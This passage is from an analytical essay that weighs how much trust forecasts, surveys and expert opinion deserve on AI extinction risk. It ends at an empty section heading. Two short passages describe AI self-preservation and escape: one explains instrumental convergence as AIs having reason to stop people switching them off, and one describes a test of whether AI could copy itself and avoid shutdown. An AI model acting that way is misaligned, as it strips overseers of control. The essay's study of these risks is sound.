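The developers probably failed to notice because they did each task only once. A developer who fixes a bug with AI in two hours never sees how long it would have taken her without it, so she can have plenty of experience with the tool and still get no feedback on whether it saves her time. METR could make that comparison only by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI.

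The trial had only sixteen developers, and they already knew their projects very well, which may have left AI less room to help them. It also used tools from early 2025, which companies have since replaced several times, so it isn't a reliable guide to how much AI helps programmers now. The developers weren't AI researchers, but AI researchers often make the same kind of judgement. A researcher who says that AI is already speeding up her lab is giving a reason to expect recursive self-improvement, and the trial's results make it worth asking how she measured the speedup.

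### Forecasting the pace of AI

The developers overestimated what AI could do for them, but in the largest test of AI forecasts scored so far, people underestimated AI progress.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, meaning people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded participants both for accurate forecasts and for persuading each other. They didn't persuade each other much. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki.

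No one can score those answers yet, but by mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled. Four were about how well AI would do on hard tests. Three of these covered MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, and AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

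| What the question measured | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column can be read as a likelihood ratio, so someone who couldn't decide in 2022 which group had the better picture of AI progress should have moved towards the experts after each result. The combined ratio is probably much closer to 4 than to 65, which is roughly what multiplying the four ratios gives. Multiplying is valid only if the results are independent, and these were not, because language models that improve faster than expected will tend to beat expectations on all four tests at once. The experts were also wrong to think each of the four outcomes less likely than not, though they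 were less wrong than the other group.

The AI experts may have been less wrong than the superforecasters because people who choose to study a technology tend to expect it to advance quickly, and AI happened to do so. Climate experts also expected faster progress in their field than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were less accurate. The median climate expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. Two fields are too few to tell whether this explanation is right, but anyone who wants to credit AI experts with special insight should want to rule it out.

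Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical accuracy would have put them near the bottom 3% of participants. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules: predict no change, or extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Tetlock's political experts also did worse than similar rules.

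The Forecasting Research Institute then compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the tournament's results don't support dismissing either the worried participants or the calm ones as bad forecasters.

A correlation near zero doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for judging catastrophe. Most participants had similar accuracy, and with only 38 questions, luck decided much of the ranking, which would hide any modest connection. Many questions were also about things like hydrogen prices, and there is no obvious reason skill at those would make someone right about AI. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what a human mind can) exists.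 Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

The tournament and METR's trial are consistent, because a model can improve very quickly at exam questions and still slow down an expert working on code she knows well. A researcher who says that AI is advancing faster than people think could mean test scores or useful work. The tournament supports her claim about test scores up to 2025, but it provides little evidence about useful work, and the developers in METR's trial show how easily she could misjudge that.

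### The sceptics' record

Sceptics have made predictions too. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has doubted stories of AI catastrophe since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who worries about AI, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he regards such debates as a spectator sport. He agreed with Alexander that bets are valuable, but said they should be about "verifiable predictions" and not about who wins over an audience.

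Alexander answered with his own open letter, which reviewed Pinker's predictions. By Alexander's account, Pinker has doubted that AI would get much more intelligent ever since GPT-2 in 2019. In 2022 they joined an argument that began when Gary Marcus observed that GPT-3 failed at very simple sums. For example, it couldn't reliably give the number of trophies on a table after someone put down two and then added another. Alexander argued that larger models would overcome such failures and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could add two and one. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models still failed to infer that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening must have been alive in the afternoon. He wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

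Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who took part in the 2022 argument, wrote in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker, Marcus and others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Both sides described the same model accurately, but Pinker mistakenly treated its blunders as a guide to later models. A blunder shows what the present model can't do, but you need to compare at least two models to learn how quickly such blunders are disappearing. Alexander extended the trend, using one of the two simple rules that individual participants in the tournament failed to beat.

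Pinker concedes in his letter that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't expect companies to release them so recklessly, according to *哈佛大学心理学家* on the Chinese technology site IT之家, which relays a report by The Decoder. The dangers he now takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints.

Still, Alexander chose the list as Pinker's opponent and had no reason to include anything Pinker got right. Some of the items are also too vague to score. "I doubt it will improve exponentially" has no measure or deadline, and AI could have improved a great deal without improving exponentially. The question about trophies is the best example on the list because anybody could check it by asking the next model.

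In his November reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker in turn checks "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote and that ends, in one version, with AI exterminating humanity. He points out that its authors named 2027 as their most likely year and that 2027 was then about six weeks away.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because the most likely single year can still be unlikely. If someone gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, 2027 is their most likely year, but they are 85% sure it won't happen then. Pinker acknowledges that the authors' median dates were somewhat later. 2027 also can't be their year for extinction, because the AI kills people in mid-2030 in the passage he quotes. If 2027 passes uneventfully, readers should trust the forecast less, but only roughly in proportion to the probability assigned to that year.

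In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the doomer community's predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception". Mock mainly complains that doomers didn't foresee how politicians would behave, and he may well be right about that. But to show that someone has a bad record, you have to count all their predictions, including the ones that came true. Jensen Huang's remark that the doomers' record is "literally horrible" needs the same evidence. At least one of their predictions, Alexander's about larger models, would count as correct.

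Alexander and Pinker are not AI researchers, so their successes and failures are weak evidence of how far to trust people who are. They are relevant because sceptical intuitions need checking too, and the sceptical intuition in this case failed the test that people could run.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

Pinker still calls most doomer scenarios "preposterous", and whether that is justified depends on which argument he relies on. One, as IT之家 describes it, is that such scenarios rest on confusing intelligence with a wish to dominate. That could be true however capable AI becomes, so his mistakes about GPT-3 don't count against it. Another, which Alexander quotes, is that any intelligent system solves some problems and not others, and can know only what it learns through observation and experiment. If he infers from this that AI will stop well short of superintelligence, he is again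 predicting what AI won't be able to do, which he got wrong with GPT-3.

An invented example shows how much a mistaken forecast about capabilities can affect an estimate of extinction risk. Suppose that in 2022 someone thought superintelligence had a 20% chance of arriving by 2050, and a 5% chance of killing everyone if it arrived. They would have put the risk of extinction by that route at 20% × 5% = 1%. If progress since then persuades them to raise the 20% to 60%, the risk becomes 3%. To reach 10%, they would also have to raise the 5% to about 17%. Fast progress gives them some reason to raise it, since it leaves less time for alignment research, but they can't work out by how much from scores on a mathematics test.

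The speed of progress matters even less when a forecast's deadline is far away. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate was for extinction by 2100. Someone who already expected superintelligence well before then would have little reason to change that estimate just because AI won Olympiad gold several years earlier than forecast.

Predicting capabilities, experimental results and catastrophes takes different skills. People can predict test scores well by extending the trend, because scores have risen fairly steadily for years. Predicting whether a particular method will work, or what a particular dataset will do to a model, requires knowing which details matter. Wen's experts had read widely in their fields and still did no better than chance. Catastrophes have no trend to extend, and nobody has been able to learn from earlier cases which details matter. Someone who is very good at predicting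 test scores may therefore have no idea which training methods are dangerous.

A researcher who has repeatedly been right about what the next models could do deserves to be believed, within limits, when she says that the one after them will arrive sooner than people expect. Her record is a much weaker reason to believe her when she says that alignment is hard. Knowing whether she can predict how training changes a model's behaviour would help more there, and Chen and colleagues' questions could test this if researchers answered them.

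Alexander's record supports him in the same limited way. He was right that GPT-4 would be able to count the trophies, which is a good reason to listen when he says that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. Pinker reports that Alexander has also put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points". Alexander's success with the trophies does little to support his estimate, because he could have been just as right about them if the chance of extinction were one in a thousand.

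## How much does it add that many researchers share the worry?

One researcher who is convinced that AI might kill everyone could easily be mistaken, but the combined judgment of thousands of researchers might be more accurate. When a crowd at a fair guesses the weight of an ox, most people are some way off, yet the average is often close because the high guesses cancel the low ones. But mistakes that everyone makes don't cancel, so how the researchers came to be worried matters as well as how many there are.

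### What researchers say when someone asks them

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey. The team wrote to every author they could reach who had published at one of six top venues the year before, and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. They asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

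The fourth survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the same question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The doubling of the median makes the shift in opinion look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents change their answers. The mean rose by about two percentage points.

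In 2022, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. By the end of 2024, they had moved that date 18 years earlier, to 2042. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose only slightly over the same period, perhaps because the catastrophe question has no deadline.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked researchers more directly about alignment. They summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI would do exactly what people ask for, which may not be what they want. About 57% of respondents thought this problem was harder than other problems in AI, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today. Slower AI progress would have made 35% of respondents most optimistic, and faster progress 38%.

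The worry that many researchers share is milder than Hubinger's, which is about extinction within ten years. A survey respondent who gives a 10% chance might be thinking of permanent disempowerment in 2150.

All these answers predate the events of 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October, and more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more. That share is close to the earlier figures, but the question was different, and with so few respondents the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower.

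### How far to trust the numbers

Some of the answers contradict each other. In 2023, a randomly chosen group of researchers gave a median probability of 10% that human *inability to control* AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Another group, asked about AI advances in general, gave a median of 5%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from loss of control can't be more likely than one from AI in general. The groups were large enough that chance probably doesn't explain the difference. Mentioning loss of control may have raised the estimates by bringing a frightening picture to mind.

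The effects are bigger for questions about dates. When researchers named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, their answers averaged 17 years away, while the probabilities others gave for fixed years implied 34 years. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation rather than every task, the date was about 70 years later.

People who aren't used to small probabilities might also say 5% when they mean something tiny. In a related study, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk almost a million times lower after seeing examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a researcher whose real estimate was one in a million would probably have entered 0% or 1%. She adds that if reflection corrected the mistake, researchers who have thought a lot about the subject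 should give much lower numbers than the others, but theirs are similar or slightly higher. This is good reason to think most respondents don't regard the risk as negligible. But answers are too sensitive to wording for the difference between 5% and 10% to count as evidence.

High estimates also don't show that extinction is researchers' main worry. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes thousands of written answers in which researchers mostly raised more immediate social concerns. Both results can be right, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still mention deepfakes first when asked what worries them.

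Definitions matter even more when people compare headlines. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But $100 billion in losses, which a single bad hurricane can cause, was enough to count as a catastrophe.

Critics more often object that worried people are keener to fill in such surveys. For the fourth survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and about 10% replied. Roughly 760 researchers, or 4% of those invited, gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, so in principle a small worried minority could have produced the whole result.

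Grace has a strong answer, based on the 2023 survey. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. About 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few quit over the questions about extinction. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply and tended to give higher risk estimates, which would make the overall figures too low. Most importantly, people who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. People who have thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have filled in the survey to spread alarm about it.

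But if people who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, the survey can't be mainly measuring the results of careful thought. Many respondents may say 5% on the spot when something seems unlikely but possible.

Grace makes a modest claim for the surveys that holds despite these objections. They show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. People used to say that nobody in the field did, which would have been reassuring if true.

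### Do people worry because they know more?

Researchers who know the arguments may deserve more weight than the average respondent. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though that statement is easy to accept. About 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

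Field also asked how well they knew certain ideas from alignment research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals. For example, an AI told to run a factory and an AI told to cure a disease would both do better if nobody switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent it. Only 21% of the experts knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had *heard* of it, which doesn't fit these figures.)

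The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But the links were weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

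Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with alignment research rather than from disagreement with it. If so, people should become more worried when they learn the arguments. Field tested this by randomly giving each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants' opinions barely changed, whichever text they read.

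This is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge causes concern. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes' reading is also a poor substitute for years of familiarity.

It is at least as plausible that concern leads people to read. Someone who is frightened by AI looks up the arguments, learns the vocabulary and may eventually take a job in AI safety. Fewer than a dozen of Field's respondents worked in AI safety, and most of them came from the fellowship through which Field ran the survey. They know the terms because of their work, and many probably chose that work because they were already worried. The correlation is so weak that these few people could account for much of it.

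The most concerned of Field's experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others, so a sceptic could argue that they may worry because they don't understand how AI works. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55% of researchers thought that people's concerns about future AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. But the sceptic's argument is no better than the original one, because it also infers a cause from a correlation.

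Even if learning the arguments makes people worry, that wouldn't show that the arguments are good. People who know astrological terms like "trine" probably take astrology more seriously than people who don't. Following the same researchers for several years would at least show whether knowledge or worry usually comes first. Someone would still have to check the arguments to find out whether the worry is justified.

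### Counting opinions that aren't independent

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question. The models' estimate was 10%, the same as the median in AI Impacts' latest survey. This shouldn't count as agreement from 241 more experts because, as Kauk points out, the models' answers are not independent and probably reflect their training data, which includes published polls of experts.

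Researchers' views are partly independent, but polls of other researchers can influence them. If a respondent puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% because Hinton does, counting both answers counts Hinton's judgment twice.

The decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out in 1985 how much such overlap matters. Suppose each researcher's estimate equals the right answer plus an error. Suppose also that the errors all have the same variance, σ², and that any two researchers' errors have the same correlation, ρ. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical.

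If the errors were unrelated, the average of *n* estimates would have an error variance of σ²/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as more people join. With correlated errors, the variance is instead

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

To find how many independent researchers would be equally informative, set this equal to σ² divided by an unknown number and solve for that number. The answer is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

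| Correlation between errors | 10 researchers count as | 100 count as | 1,000 count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If the errors in researchers' judgments have a correlation of 0.3, a thousand researchers provide about as much evidence as 3.3 independent ones, and the last 900 add almost nothing. For any positive correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent researchers never exceeds 1/ρ, no matter how many share the worry.

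The 0.3 correlation is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real figure for AI risk. Measuring it would require many similar questions with known answers. Researchers also differ in accuracy, and some pairs share many more errors than others. Two colleagues who eat lunch together might make nearly the same mistakes, so after hearing from both, we would learn more from a roboticist on another continent than from a third member of their lunch group.

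The formula also assumes that errors average zero, so the part people share is as likely to make estimates too low as too high. Averaging can't correct a bias that pushes everyone the same way. If a mistaken argument has raised every researcher's estimate by ten percentage points, the average of a million estimates will still be ten points too high.

In the earlier example, learning that one researcher was convinced multiplied the odds that alignment is very hard by 1.6, which raised a person's credence from 10% to 15%. Ten convinced researchers whose views were independent would raise it to 92%. If the ten count as 2.7 independent researchers, they would raise it to roughly 28%, and even a thousand convinced researchers would raise it only to about 35%.

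That calculation assumes everyone consulted was convinced. But in the example, 80% of researchers would be convinced if alignment were very hard, and 50% would be convinced if it weren't. A survey in which half the researchers were convinced would therefore be evidence that alignment *isn't* very hard, even if that half came to a thousand people. A long list of worried experts means little until you know how many experts aren't on it, and how many would probably be worried even if the worry were unfounded.

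This is why interviews with worried insiders add less than they seem to. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published conversations with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But Palisade says the sample isn't representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed to talk were mainly people with something to say, and a disproportionate number came from safety teams.

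### How a group comes to share a belief

Alignment research attracts people who already think alignment is a serious problem. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 1,000 students read the arguments for AI risk, and 100 of them are convinced. Sixty of the convinced students go into alignment research, along with 10 of the unconvinced, who just find it interesting. Now 86% of the field is convinced, although only 10% of the students who read the arguments were. A survey of the field would greatly overstate how convincing people find the arguments.

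The same thing happens among people who build AI. Those who think that building superintelligence will probably kill everyone are less likely to apply for jobs building it, and some who do join later leave, as Coxon did. So the people who stay may be less worried than the whole group that looked into the risk. AI Impacts' surveys don't show which effect is larger at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

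Arguments go through a similar selection. In his 2023 essay *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere worries that people put more effort into finding and spreading arguments for AI doom than arguments against it. A newcomer would then find many polished arguments on one side and a few casual objections on the other, and might be persuaded even if the truth lay in the middle. Sempere also distrusts long chains of reasoning built from imprecise concepts, and thinks the communities most worried about AI have some bad intellectual habits.

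He is arguing against near-certainty, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, and he still considers the risk important. His point about selection seems right to me when applied to the number of arguments, but it doesn't show that any particular argument fails. It also applies to arguments that AI is safe, since a company that sells AI can pay many people to explain why its products are safe.

Many of the most worried people also know one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes three of them who sounded much more alarmed that autumn: Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of "AI 2027", Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. Cotra and Christiano are married. The most influential new evidence was a single METR report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, from which Anthropic had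 redacted the most important data. To the extent that worried people relied on that report, an error in it would make them all wrong.

When three researchers who are friends share a worry, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who reached the same view independently. Their friendship doesn't show that the worry is false. People often become friends because they agree about something important, and experts in other fields, such as volcanology, know one another too.

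A paid job at an AI company could push researchers' opinions in either direction. Frightening claims can make a company's product sound powerful, and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites people to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her, according to SMARTmania. But building something you think might kill your family is uncomfortable, and researchers can relieve that discomfort by leaving or by becoming more optimistic. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduces the risks. He may be right, but a person in his position would need to believe this to stay, whether or not it were true.

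The AI Impacts data give little sign that employers determine what researchers think about the risk. In 2023, the median estimate was at least 5% among both industry and university researchers. However, a difference confined to a few leading companies would not show up in that comparison.

Giving up equity, as Coxon did, is good evidence of sincerity. It would also be evidence that AI is dangerous, but only if sincere believers made such sacrifices more often when they were right than when they were wrong. There is little reason to expect that. In 1844, some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they sincerely expected Christ to return that October. He did not, and they went hungry that winter. At most, the prospect of losing a lot of money might make someone check their reasoning more carefully first.

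### When equally informed people disagree

Surveys show how many researchers hold each view, but a researcher with a view also needs to know how to respond to colleagues who disagree. Philosophers have mostly debated this using simpler cases. In an example from David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and take the other answer about as seriously as their own. This is a conciliatory view of disagreement. Adam Elga defends a well-known version, on which you should give an equal's opinion the same weight as your own.

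Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose the evidence supports $43, and the friend who got $45 forgot to carry a digit. The friend who calculated correctly has better grounds for her answer, and it seems odd that she should lose all that advantage just because someone else made a mistake. Views that let her keep most of her confidence are called steadfast. Conciliationists reply that the friend who forgot the digit feels just as sure of her own answer.

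An alignment researcher who has found a specific flaw in a colleague's safety plan can reasonably stand by that criticism until the colleague answers it. She has a weaker case for standing by a 30% estimate of the chance of extinction that she can't derive from anything. A minister or funder who hasn't worked through the arguments has no reasoning of their own to defend, so they have more reason to give weight to both sides.

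It is hard to tell who counts as an equal in the dispute over AI. Elga notes that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so neither side regards the other as equally reliable on the subject. Similarly, AI researchers may think that professional forecasters don't understand the technology, while forecasters may think that AI researchers don't understand forecasting. The persuasion tournament can't settle which group is right about catastrophe, because participants' accuracy on its short-range questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of the risk.

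*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a smaller project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from the two camps to find out why they disagreed so sharply. The concerned group consisted of experts on AI and related risks, and the sceptical group consisted mainly of superforecasters. In this adversarial collaboration, the opponents worked together by exchanging arguments and looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds about the larger dispute.

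The concerned group and the sceptics barely changed their estimates of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. At the end, the concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

Giving both groups equal weight doesn't settle what to believe, because the result depends on how their estimates are averaged. The ordinary average is about 10%, while multiplying the two groups' odds and taking the square root gives about 1.7%. The ordinary average hardly depends on how low the sceptics' estimate is. If they had said one in a million, it would still be about 10%. The second method would then give 0.05%, so a few extremely confident sceptics could bring the combined estimate close to zero.

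The two groups agreed on more than a reader would guess from their headline numbers. Both thought it likely that AI would surpass people at most economically important mental work by 2100. When the question was widened to cover the next thousand years, and a collapse in population or wellbeing as well as extinction, the concerned group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things could go badly wrong, and whether the result would be as bad as extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The sceptics tended to expect slower change, with more time for people to respond, and wanted stronger evidence before accepting a claim with no precedent. The concerned group thought that building systems smarter than people, without knowing how to control their goals, was dangerous enough to justify a high estimate already.

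The groups also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yet they expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap. The rest depends mostly on what each group expects to happen later.

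## Can expert judgement count on a claim that cannot yet be tested?

No experiment available today can settle the remaining disagreement between the concerned group and the sceptics. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should disregard both groups' probability estimates. They argued this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) and republished the essay in October 2026, when such estimates were widely reported. In a new preface, they write that the latest estimates are no more rigorous than those of two years earlier.

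Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could convince a sceptic. If the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without seeing their evidence. A forecaster could point to similar past cases, calculate the number from a model that both sides trust, or cite her record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI.

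### Past cases, models and track records

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but in car insurance a different choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. The choice matters more in politics. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, so someone estimating the chance that Greece would leave could have looked at failed negotiations, or at countries withdrawing from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that human extinction from AI differs from these cases only in degree, but think the difference is enormous. People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or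 to lose control of it.

An estimate of extinction risk can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference class. Someone who treats AI as another new technology will start near zero, because no technology has wiped out humanity. The starting estimate will be much higher for someone who treats AI as the arrival of a more intelligent species. Past cases can't show which of these comparisons is right.

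Scientists can calculate the risk of an asteroid disaster even though nobody has seen one. They have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how much rarer impacts become as asteroids get larger, and extend the pattern to the largest ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some forecasters estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as many computations as a human brain, but this assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and the estimate doesn't cover whether people would lose control of AI. Breaking the question into steps doesn't solve the problem either, because the figure for each step is still a judgement.

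Narayanan and Kapoor object to relying on a forecaster's track record instead. They argue that skill at predicting elections wouldn't make anyone believe a forecaster's predictions about aliens, and that nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast of extinction. They add that a track record would hardly reveal whether someone exaggerates very small risks.

They illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same, except that she never goes below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Forecasters usually compare records with scoring rules, which reward people for giving high probabilities to what actually happened. Under one common rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster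 would have the better score, and under another, about a trillion. So many are needed because the other forecaster's mistake affects only 1% of the events and barely changes her score on each.

But the calculation depends on mixing rare events with common ones. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. She should expect about three to happen, but almost certainly none will. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5%. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore expose gross exaggeration. They still wouldn't show whether someone who is good at judging rare floods and plane crashes is also good at judging AI, so the first objection still holds.

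Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage people to give higher probabilities, because one popular rule imposes an unlimited penalty for saying 0% about something that then happens. This argument seems less convincing. A person who finds 1% and one in a million equally plausible should give the average, about 0.5%. They acknowledge in a footnote that the rules reward people for reporting this average. An insurer would use it too, so it isn't inflated.

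Their stronger argument is that the estimates vary widely. In the persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Participants' written reasons were mostly speculation. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

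Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that forecasters' hunches about extinction are no more credible than anyone else's. The AI experts' better forecasts of AI progress give some reason to trust them on how soon very capable AI will arrive, but nobody has shown any skill at judging what happens after that.

### Reasons a government can give

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a government owes people an explanation if it acts on a forecaster's number, because a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a rule against releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The people who would have benefited from those models could ask why they have to give them up, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% would be a poor answer.

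This argument is about legitimacy. A forecast could be accurate and still be a bad basis for a law if neither the forecaster nor the minister can explain it. The argument does not show that a conviction is worthless as evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that companies and other private decision-makers may find such forecasts helpful. A donor who trusts a particular researcher can fund her work without justifying that trust to the public.

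Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, so they examine why estimates might be too high and set aside why they might be too low. But a government that lets companies build dangerous systems also exposes people to a risk they haven't agreed to, and those people could ask for an explanation too.

Near the end of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor offer their own intuition that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and promise to argue for it later. A reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident about what would raise it. Their claim needs the same support they ask of the forecasters.

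Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general. In the new preface, they say that putting numbers on forecasts is usually good, and that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's long-running panel of AI experts, which he considers extremely valuable. They support forecasts of milestones, such as test scores and effects on the economy, because forecasters can build up a record on them. But they warn that a milestone can be easy to score and still reveal little. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people gave a combined 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast because the question defined intelligence as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They don't think passing such exams would even show that AI can replace workers.

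### What the replies establish

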